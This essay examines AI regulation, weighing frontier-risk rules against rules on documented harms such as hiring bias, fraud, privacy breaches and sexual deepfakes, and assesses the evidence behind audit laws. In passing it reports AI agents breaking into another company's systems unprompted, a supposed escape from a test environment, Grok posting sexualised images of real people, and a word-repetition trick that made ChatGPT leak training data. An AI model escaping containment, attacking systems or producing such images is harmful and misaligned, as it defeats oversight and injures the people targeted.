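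The two camps want to inspect different models. Bengio and colleagues would focus scrutiny on the few most powerful systems and spare "small, predictable AI models" from bureaucratic hurdles. Rules designed for the most powerful systems would therefore exempt a hiring tool that is small and predictable but biased. Inspecting every such tool at all four stages would take a very large number of inspectors.

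### One reporting system for two kinds of harm

Incident reporting is a fair test of the false-choice argument because people on both sides ask for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system that accepts reports from developers and users of their models. Precedents for such a system include the U.S. portals for reporting vehicle defects and attacks on critical infrastructure.

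Suppose a regulator learns of two events. In the first, a model escapes from its test environment, and engineers stop it just before it damages another company's systems. In the second, a company finds that its hiring software has rejected women more often than equally qualified men for a year. Whether each event counts as an "incident" depends on the definition.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) sets out two widely used definitions of an AI incident. The OECD counts events that caused harm or infringed human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts a "near harm event". *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a narrower definition. Developers would make a case that their system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and any event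 that undermined that case would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. The scientists' letter of October 2026 asks for an international registry of significant security incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

| Definition | Escape stopped just in time | A year of biased hiring |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | No, only a hazard | Yes |
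| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes |
| National-security regime | Yes | No |
| Registry of security incidents | Yes, if judged significant | No |

Only the AI Incident Database's definition clearly covers both, and a broad definition doesn't ensure that anyone reports the harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on. Sudden, dramatic harms to outspoken English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through, while bias cases that people pursue in court face more obstacles. An escape leaves traces in the developer's own logs, but each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. To find the pattern, a regulator would have to make employers submit hiring rates regularly, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Existing databases instead rely on voluntary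 reports, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out.

Both aims can share a portal, staff and confidentiality rules, but they need different reporting triggers and different people to file the reports. They also need different independent audits. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to frontier models from the start of development, while an auditor of hiring software mainly needs to know what happened to the applicants, which the employer can show them. The false-choice argument therefore works better for institutions than for the detailed duties they enforce. A legislature that sets up the institution but writes only one set of duties, as California did with SB 53's reports from frontier developers, has served only one aim.

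Regulators have limited money even for work that addresses both kinds of risk. Bengio and colleagues say regulators will need far more funding and talent than almost any current plan would give them. An agency that can afford forty inspectors, for example, must still decide how many to send to AI laboratories and how many to employers and banks. Critics fear that equality will have to wait until speculative future risks have been dealt with, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Tokson and colleagues instead expect politicians who recognise one AI risk to be readier to recognise another, but they offer no evidence for this.

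Researchers have made few attempts to join the two agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 59 of the 3,555 papers they reviewed as serious efforts to do so. They recommend starting with problems that both fields already study, such as opaque systems and weak governance. They don't ask the communities to merge, since separate lines of inquiry have value. They also warn that people can borrow the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

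### Catastrophe by accumulation

In 2023 Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI were not as "existentially serious" as his own. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the harms behind such concerns could accumulate into an existential risk. In this scenario, a disturbance begins in one part of society, such as the economy. It spreads through their connections to politics and the military, where the effects reinforce one another. Each round leaves society less able to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

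Her illustration is set in 2040 and does not depend on superintelligence. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals enter homes through networked appliances, and mass surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments can't organise a joint response because each is struggling with crises and failing infrastructure at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

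Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring.

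Kasirzadeh's account does little to help legislators choose between bills. She sets no threshold at which social harms become dangerous to civilisation, and says that not all of them have existential implications. Biased hiring might add a great deal to that danger or hardly anything. The blackout that sets off the collapse in her scenario would also far exceed the damage threshold in SB 53, so the scenario supports rules on catastrophic cyberattacks as much as rules on surveillance or propaganda. She wants both central control of the most advanced AI development, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of sector regulators that share data about accumulating harm, as financial regulators do for the banking system.

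### Neither kind of rule

Opponents of both kinds of new rule point first to existing law. An employer who discriminates can break civil rights law whether a recruiter or a program picked the candidates. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a chatbot, and people can sue a company whose carelessness injures them. Casado's marginal-risk test is based on the same point. Opponents of AI-specific rules also argue that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups can. Bengio and colleagues give the speed of progress as a reason to act early, but it also supports their opponents' case, since a law written for this year's models may fit the next ones badly.

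In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. Reuters reports that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that the White House showed little interest in regulation the following month, as calls for it grew. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also saw no need for more law on rogue AI, but only because she considers the AI Act sufficient.

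A co-author of the *Science* paper called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" in a University of Oxford press release (2024), and said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. The remark ignores the general laws that already bind AI companies. A better reply is that those laws have gaps for both documented harms and catastrophic risks. A rejected applicant rarely learns how the software treated other applicants, so she may never know that she has a case. Laws against hacking usually require that a person intended the break-in, but OpenAI disclosed that no human had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

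Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent break-ins mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. Even if he is right, engineers commonly respond to failures with safety codes, and the scientists who signed the letter are asking for one. The remaining dispute is whether companies would follow such a code without a law behind it. The signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough.

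## How strong was the evidence behind the first algorithmic discrimination rules?

Supporters of rules against documented AI harms say the evidence for those rules already exists. For algorithmic discrimination, much of that evidence comes from four investigations that journalists and academics published between 2016 and 2019. In 2021, New York City passed the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the EU, Colorado and Illinois followed with their own rules.

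The case for algorithmic discrimination rules depends on four factual claims: the software produces worse results for some groups, those results harm people, the problem is common enough to need a general rule as well as lawsuits, and the remedy, usually an audit or an impact assessment, reduces the harm. A study that proves the software produces worse results for some groups may not test whether the remedy works.

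### COMPAS and the meaning of "fair"

COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, and matched them to later arrests by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction of it.

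| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share scored medium or high (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share scored low (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share arrested again (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores had similar predictive value across races, meaning that Black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at roughly the same rate.

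Both were right about the numbers, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has a predictive value of 60% and misses 35% of reoffenders in both racial groups, its false positive rate is 45% for a group with a 51% rearrest rate and 28% for a group with a 39% rearrest rate. So when two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool whose scores mean the same thing for both must have unequal error rates of at least one kind. Better programming cannot fix this. Chouldechova points out that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, Black defendants who would not have reoffended bear more of the unnecessary punishment. She regards fairness as a social and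 ethical question that no statistic can settle.

The sharpest criticism of ProPublica's analysis came from three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reanalysed the data with the tests that psychologists use to detect bias in exams. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again within two years. For medium risk the figures were 53% and 56%, and for high risk 73% and 75%. They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get one wrongly.

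ProPublica mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) compares the share of defendants rated risky with the share who reoffended, a comparison people had mostly overlooked. COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants as risky and 51.4% reoffended, while it rated 34.8% of white defendants as risky and 39.3% reoffended.

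All these calculations treat an arrest as a crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is too high relative to the 39%, and nobody can detect this from the arrest data. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates describe the justice system as well as the defendants.

ProPublica's figures also don't show what judges did with the scores. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They estimate that the scores led judges to sentence both Black and white defendants to confinement less often, but widened the gap between the two groups. The estimate depends on a model of how judges decide, because nobody assigned the scores at random. If the estimate is right, whether COMPAS harmed Black defendants depends on whether their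 outcomes are compared with what they would have been without the software or with those of white defendants. Someone applying Martin Casado's marginal-risk test would make the first comparison, and a civil rights lawyer would make the second.

### Faces, patients and CVs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. About 80% to 86% of the people in the standard sets of test photographs were light-skinned, so a product could fail badly on dark-skinned people and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin. The products mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

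The African portraits tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the result. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within the South African parliament, whose photographs were consistent. Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Photo quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the comparison doesn't establish the actual cause. Dark skin alone can't explain the errors, because Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have had too few faces with certain features or styles of dress and hair, but the companies hadn't disclosed what they trained on.

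*Gender Shades* tested how accurately software classified photographs of parliamentarians as female or male, and the test harmed none of them. Campaigners often cite the study against police use of facial recognition, but identifying a person is a different task. *Gender Shades* raised wrongful accusation as a danger and called for separate research on identification.

The health-care study is the strongest of the four. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the program that Brauner and Chan cited, which used spending as a measure of need, and checked its scores against signs of uncontrolled illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Ranking people by illness would have raised the Black share of those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

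The researchers could trace the disparity to a single design choice because they could see the program's inputs, its scores and what happened to the patients. They worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Health systems applied the program and others like it to millions of people. However, the figures only measure who was offered help, so they don't show how much anyone's health suffered without it.

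Amazon's hiring tool is probably the best-known case, but it is the weakest as evidence. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. From 2014 an Amazon team built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software was marking women down for technical jobs. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) attributes this to training on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), adds that the tool downgraded CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges.

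Outsiders never examined Amazon's hiring software. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, and Arab News' version of the Reuters story (2018) reports that the tool's results were almost random by the time Amazon shut it down. The story is a plausible account of how a hiring tool can learn to discriminate, but no applicant is known to have lost a job because of it. In this account, Amazon also found the problem without any law requiring it to look.

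| | Disparity | Cause | Injury to real people | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Yes, in error rates | Partly: unequal rates of rearrest | Disputed | One county |
| Gender Shades | Yes, large | Suggested, not tested | Not studied | Three products in 2017 |
| Health-care program | Yes, large | Yes | Yes: sicker patients missed extra help | Millions of patients |
| Amazon's tool | Reported by insiders | Reported by insiders | None known | One trial project |

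Only one of the four was about hiring, which New York chose to regulate first, and the only thorough study of actual harm was about hospitals.

### What did lawmakers have in front of them?

New York's law came out of an earlier campaign to make the city disclose its own algorithms. Councillor Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on commercial hiring software in early 2020, and the council enacted it in late 2021 as Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law lets the employer keep using the tool whatever the audit finds.

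The council expected applicants to read the public audits and avoid biased employers, which would lead employers to demand fairer products and vendors to supply them. Published research gave only weak support for this. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, reviews earlier work on disclosure and finds that it helps some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In a 2018 experiment, a statement promising equal opportunity led fewer minority candidates to apply.

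The European Commission documented its case more fully. Its 2020 white paper on AI cited *Gender Shades*, and an impact assessment accompanied the proposed AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first draft of the assessment and passed a revised one. The assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, but it gave no comparable estimate of how much discrimination the rules would prevent.

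Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, starts with definitions and contains no findings on how often high-risk systems discriminate. California's SB 53, by comparison, opens with the legislature's reasons for acting. Colorado passed its law ten months after New York began enforcing its hiring audit requirement, too early for anyone to know whether the audits had made hiring fairer.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2024, when HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act. Since January 2026, an employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postal codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law doesn't require audits, so an employer whose software doesn't discriminate has to do little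 more than give notice. Because HB 3773 extends a ban that already applied to human recruiters, legislators did not need to know how common biased software was or whether audits work.

Many states set up committees to study AI before they legislated. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found 31 such committees and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. The reports discuss benefits more than risks, and they tend to describe risks briefly and in general terms. They mostly discuss risks one at a time, whereas researchers tend to trace harm to the way people and software interact. Legislators also hear evidence from witnesses and lobbyists, but a committee's report is where a state would be expected to set out how often AI tools injure people and which remedies reduce the injury. Few of these reports give that sort of detail.

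### What a bias audit measures

New York's audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and the software advances 200 of the men and 170 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 42.5 ÷ 50, or 0.85. American employment lawyers use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look, so this tool looks acceptable.

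Suppose that 200 of the men and 240 of the women were qualified, and that the software advanced only qualified people. It would then have advanced every qualified man but only 71% of the qualified women. The impact ratio would still be 0.85, because it doesn't account for qualifications. This can also count against an employer. If few of the women who applied were qualified, a tool that advanced all the qualified applicants and no one else could score below 0.8.

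Pooled data can also hide a disparity at one employer. The city lets employers who use the same vendor's model combine their data for an audit. The 800 applicants might have applied to two companies, with 200 men and 200 women at each. The first advanced 100 men and 60 women, a ratio of 0.6. The second advanced 100 men and 110 women. Together they advanced 200 men and 170 women, so the pooled audit would show a ratio of 0.85.

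When a tool gives candidates scores instead of a yes or no, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for the auditing company Holistic AI, showed in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, so an employer who interviewed only those 20 would meet no women.

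The law also doesn't cover age or disability, and it lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* found that published reports left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't settle whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Only an audit of the whole process would catch, for instance, a recruiter who ignores the software's advice about women. Audits also lack a human baseline. No law makes employers publish their recruiters' impact ratios, so an applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may be assessed by a recruiter with a lower one.

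### How the New York law worked out

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits as part of the *Null Compliance* study, spending up to half an hour on each site, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

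The students found no audit for 95% of the employers in their sample, but nobody can tell how many of those employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the software's score and a recruiter's rating equally is exempt. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether the rules apply. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that it didn't need an audit. The sample also came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence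 about warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits were suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios they reported, nine were below 0.8. Yet professional auditors said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad audit makes financial sense because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a published bad ratio could help a plaintiff win far more in a discrimination suit. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how common biased hiring software is, and they can't show whether it became less common after 2023.

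One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs. The law changed that company's behaviour, but whether it helped applicants depends on how fair the company's recruiters are.

City officials did little to find out more. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, and most of the calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found hardly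 any problems, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the money to do more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to study why so few people complain or to look for violators on its own initiative. The small number of complaints isn't reassuring, because most applicants don't know when software has rejected them, and the students' experience suggests they wouldn't find the audit if they looked.

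Audit laws might still work with better enforcement. New York has tested a weak version, in which employers decide whether the law covers them and applicants are expected to catch violations. The results for that version are poor, but they don't show what would happen if an agency with technical staff chose which tools to audit, obtained the data and could order changes. That would be closer to what Obermeyer and his colleagues did with the hospital software.

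### Mobley v. Workday

The most important hiring case doesn't rely on any AI law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 under federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination. He says employers using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

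In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for job seekers aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this a "low bar". In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that applicants may sue over a neutral-looking practice that discriminates by age, without proving intent (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

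No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A hundred rejections could result from a biased tool or a crowded job market. In the March ruling, the judge dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how the software had disadvantaged that plaintiff, which is hard for an applicant to know before the court orders Workday to hand over its data. The case supports Casado's argument that old laws apply to new software. It also supports his opponents, since more than three years of litigation have produced no public measurement of what the tool does. A New York audit wouldn't have measured the age discrimination alleged in the main claim, because those audits leave out age.

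Existing law has worked against crude discrimination. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

### Language models as recruiters

Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments in which a language model rates CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Any change in the rating can therefore be attributed to the name, so these experiments show causation better than the COMPAS analysis or *Gender Shades* could. But their results conflict on which groups receive lower ratings.

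Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three models to match CVs to job descriptions. The models favored white-sounding names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. An and colleagues (2025) had five popular models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models rated women higher than men with the same qualifications and Black men lower, which would change a typical candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. The gaps in interview rates reached 12%.

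Different models and tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias when the prompts were plain but not when they were realistic. This is the most useful result for regulation, because an auditor who used the plain prompts would have passed models that favoured some groups in more realistic conditions. Vendors also update models often, so an annual audit may describe software that employers no longer use.

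None of these experiments involved a real applicant, and they can't show how many employers let a language model reject people without reading the CVs themselves. They are evidence against the assumption, which the Amazon story encouraged, that hiring software will simply copy old prejudices. A rule that tests only for harm to women and minorities would miss some of the bias researchers have since found. Local Law 144 avoids this problem because its ratios compare every group with the one the tool selects most often.

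### Which links were strong?

When the first rules passed, lawmakers had good evidence that automated systems can treat groups very differently. In one case, in health care, they also had excellent evidence of the cause. But there was little evidence that hiring software had harmed people, and hardly anyone had measured how often it did. Employers were partly responsible for this gap because they held the data, and that is a fair argument for requiring them to disclose it.

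Lawmakers mostly assumed that audits and impact assessments would reduce discrimination. In the cost-benefit test p × r × H > c, the founding studies helped establish p, the chance of harm, and to a lesser extent H, its size, but they provided almost no evidence on r, the share of the harm that a rule would prevent. New York's experience suggests that r is small when employers can exempt themselves and keep bad results private. The hospital study suggests that r can be large when an investigator has the data and the developer is willing to change the product. Colorado's and the EU's duties were more demanding than New York's, but neither set took effect early enough for anyone to measure its results before politicians began to cut it back.

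The Illinois law rested on the fewest assumptions because it bans discrimination itself and leaves employers to work out how to avoid it. Its weakness is that someone still has to prove the discrimination happened.

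## Are rules on AI fraud, privacy and sexual deepfakes overdue?

People who say rules on documented AI harms are overdue usually mean fraud, privacy breaches and fake sexual images as well as discrimination. Hardly anyone disputes that these harms happen, but a rule is overdue only if it would close a gap in existing law. That gap is much wider for some of these harms than for others.

### Fraud

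The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints it classed as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
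|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |

"AI related" means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI, so the count would include someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading bot" even if the swindler used no AI, but would miss someone who never realised that a voice was cloned. The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The comparison doesn't show this, though it may be true, because the rest of the money could have gone to swindlers who didn't use AI. The FBI also had no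 AI-related category in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

Voice-cloning fraud is even harder to count. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. But scammers made these calls long before they could clone voices, and the FBI doesn't count cloned calls separately. The technology is good enough to deceive people. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. They also find that data on how often such crimes happen is poor, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them.

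In one case, a fraud fairly clearly succeeded because of AI. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues settled those doubts. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, which Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made from publicly available footage. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million in total before checking with head office.

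Fraud was already a crime in Hong Kong, as it is nearly everywhere. In the United States, the wire fraud statute covers schemes to take money by deception over the phone or the internet, whatever tools the fraudster uses. It carries up to 20 years in prison. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered automated calls that use AI voices.

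A new offence of AI fraud would therefore add little. The main problem is that victims rarely get their money back and police rarely reach the caller. Britain has partly addressed this with a rule that doesn't mention AI. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, which gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. In September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government should address how platforms optimise advertising, which may help scams spread.

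### Faces and training data

Clearview AI, which scraped photos of faces from the web, has had more trouble with privacy regulators than almost any other AI company. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They relied on the EU's general data protection law, which predates the AI Act, and ordered the company to stop collecting images of their residents or to delete the ones it had. Clearview has no office in the EU and said the law didn't apply to it. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines hadn't changed the company's conduct, and that it was looking into holding the directors personally liable.

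The British regulator also ordered deletion in 2022 and fined Clearview about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the decision the following year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

European law already prohibited what Clearview did, but Europe lacked a way to enforce that law against a company abroad. The AI Act has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, which makes the prohibition clearer but no easier to enforce against a foreign company.

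The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a person's rights depend heavily on where they live. Illinois's biometric law helped people win a settlement from Clearview, which had collected images of their faces, but the terms were odd. The victims received a 23% stake in the company instead of cash, so they now gain if Clearview does well. The stake was worth about $52 million at the $225 million valuation the parties used.

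The law on training data is less settled. It works best when a company has broken a promise. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had trained on them. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data. But in May 2025 a German appeals court in Cologne refused, in fast-track proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so.

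Evidence of harm from training is also thinner. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data, including a real person's contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. Models can therefore leak personal information, but most people whose posts were used to train a model couldn't point to any loss. Whether a rule is overdue depends on whether using someone's data without permission is wrong in itself. It would be under the rights-based view that Müller and Spielkamp defend, but it would hardly count as a harm under Martin Casado's marginal-risk test.

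### Sexual deepfakes

The most useful figure that Bengio and colleagues report comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had made fake or otherwise non-consensual intimate images of them. The true share could be higher because some victims never find out, though these are unverified self-reports. Bengio and colleagues also repeat the often-cited figure that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic and report that 15% of British adults have seen deepfake pornography, but neither figure measures how many people are harmed. Women and girls are the main targets, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from a photograph, on their classmates.

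American law already dealt with part of this. Nearly every state had a law on intimate images shared without consent, according to the National Association of Counties' *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*. Many of these laws predated convincing fakes, and only some, such as New York's, expressly included altered images. Victims had been able to sue in federal court since 2022, but the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that it was unsettled whether this right extended to deepfakes. No federal law required ordinary platforms to take the images down.

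The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery", meaning a fake that a reasonable person couldn't tell from the real thing. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

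Around the new year of 2026, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. At the time, the criminal offence was in force but the removal duty wasn't. Users replied to women's photos by asking Grok to show them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate counts images rather than victims, and its broad definition of "sexualised" includes swimwear. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The company first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

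Much of this would have fallen outside the Take It Down Act even with the removal duty in force. The Act defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, so it doesn't cover a fake that only shows someone in a bikini. It also punishes whoever "knowingly" publishes an image, which applies more clearly to a person who uploads a fake than to a company whose chatbot posts one at a user's request. It doesn't prohibit offering a tool that makes these images.

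### Enforcing the Take It Down Act

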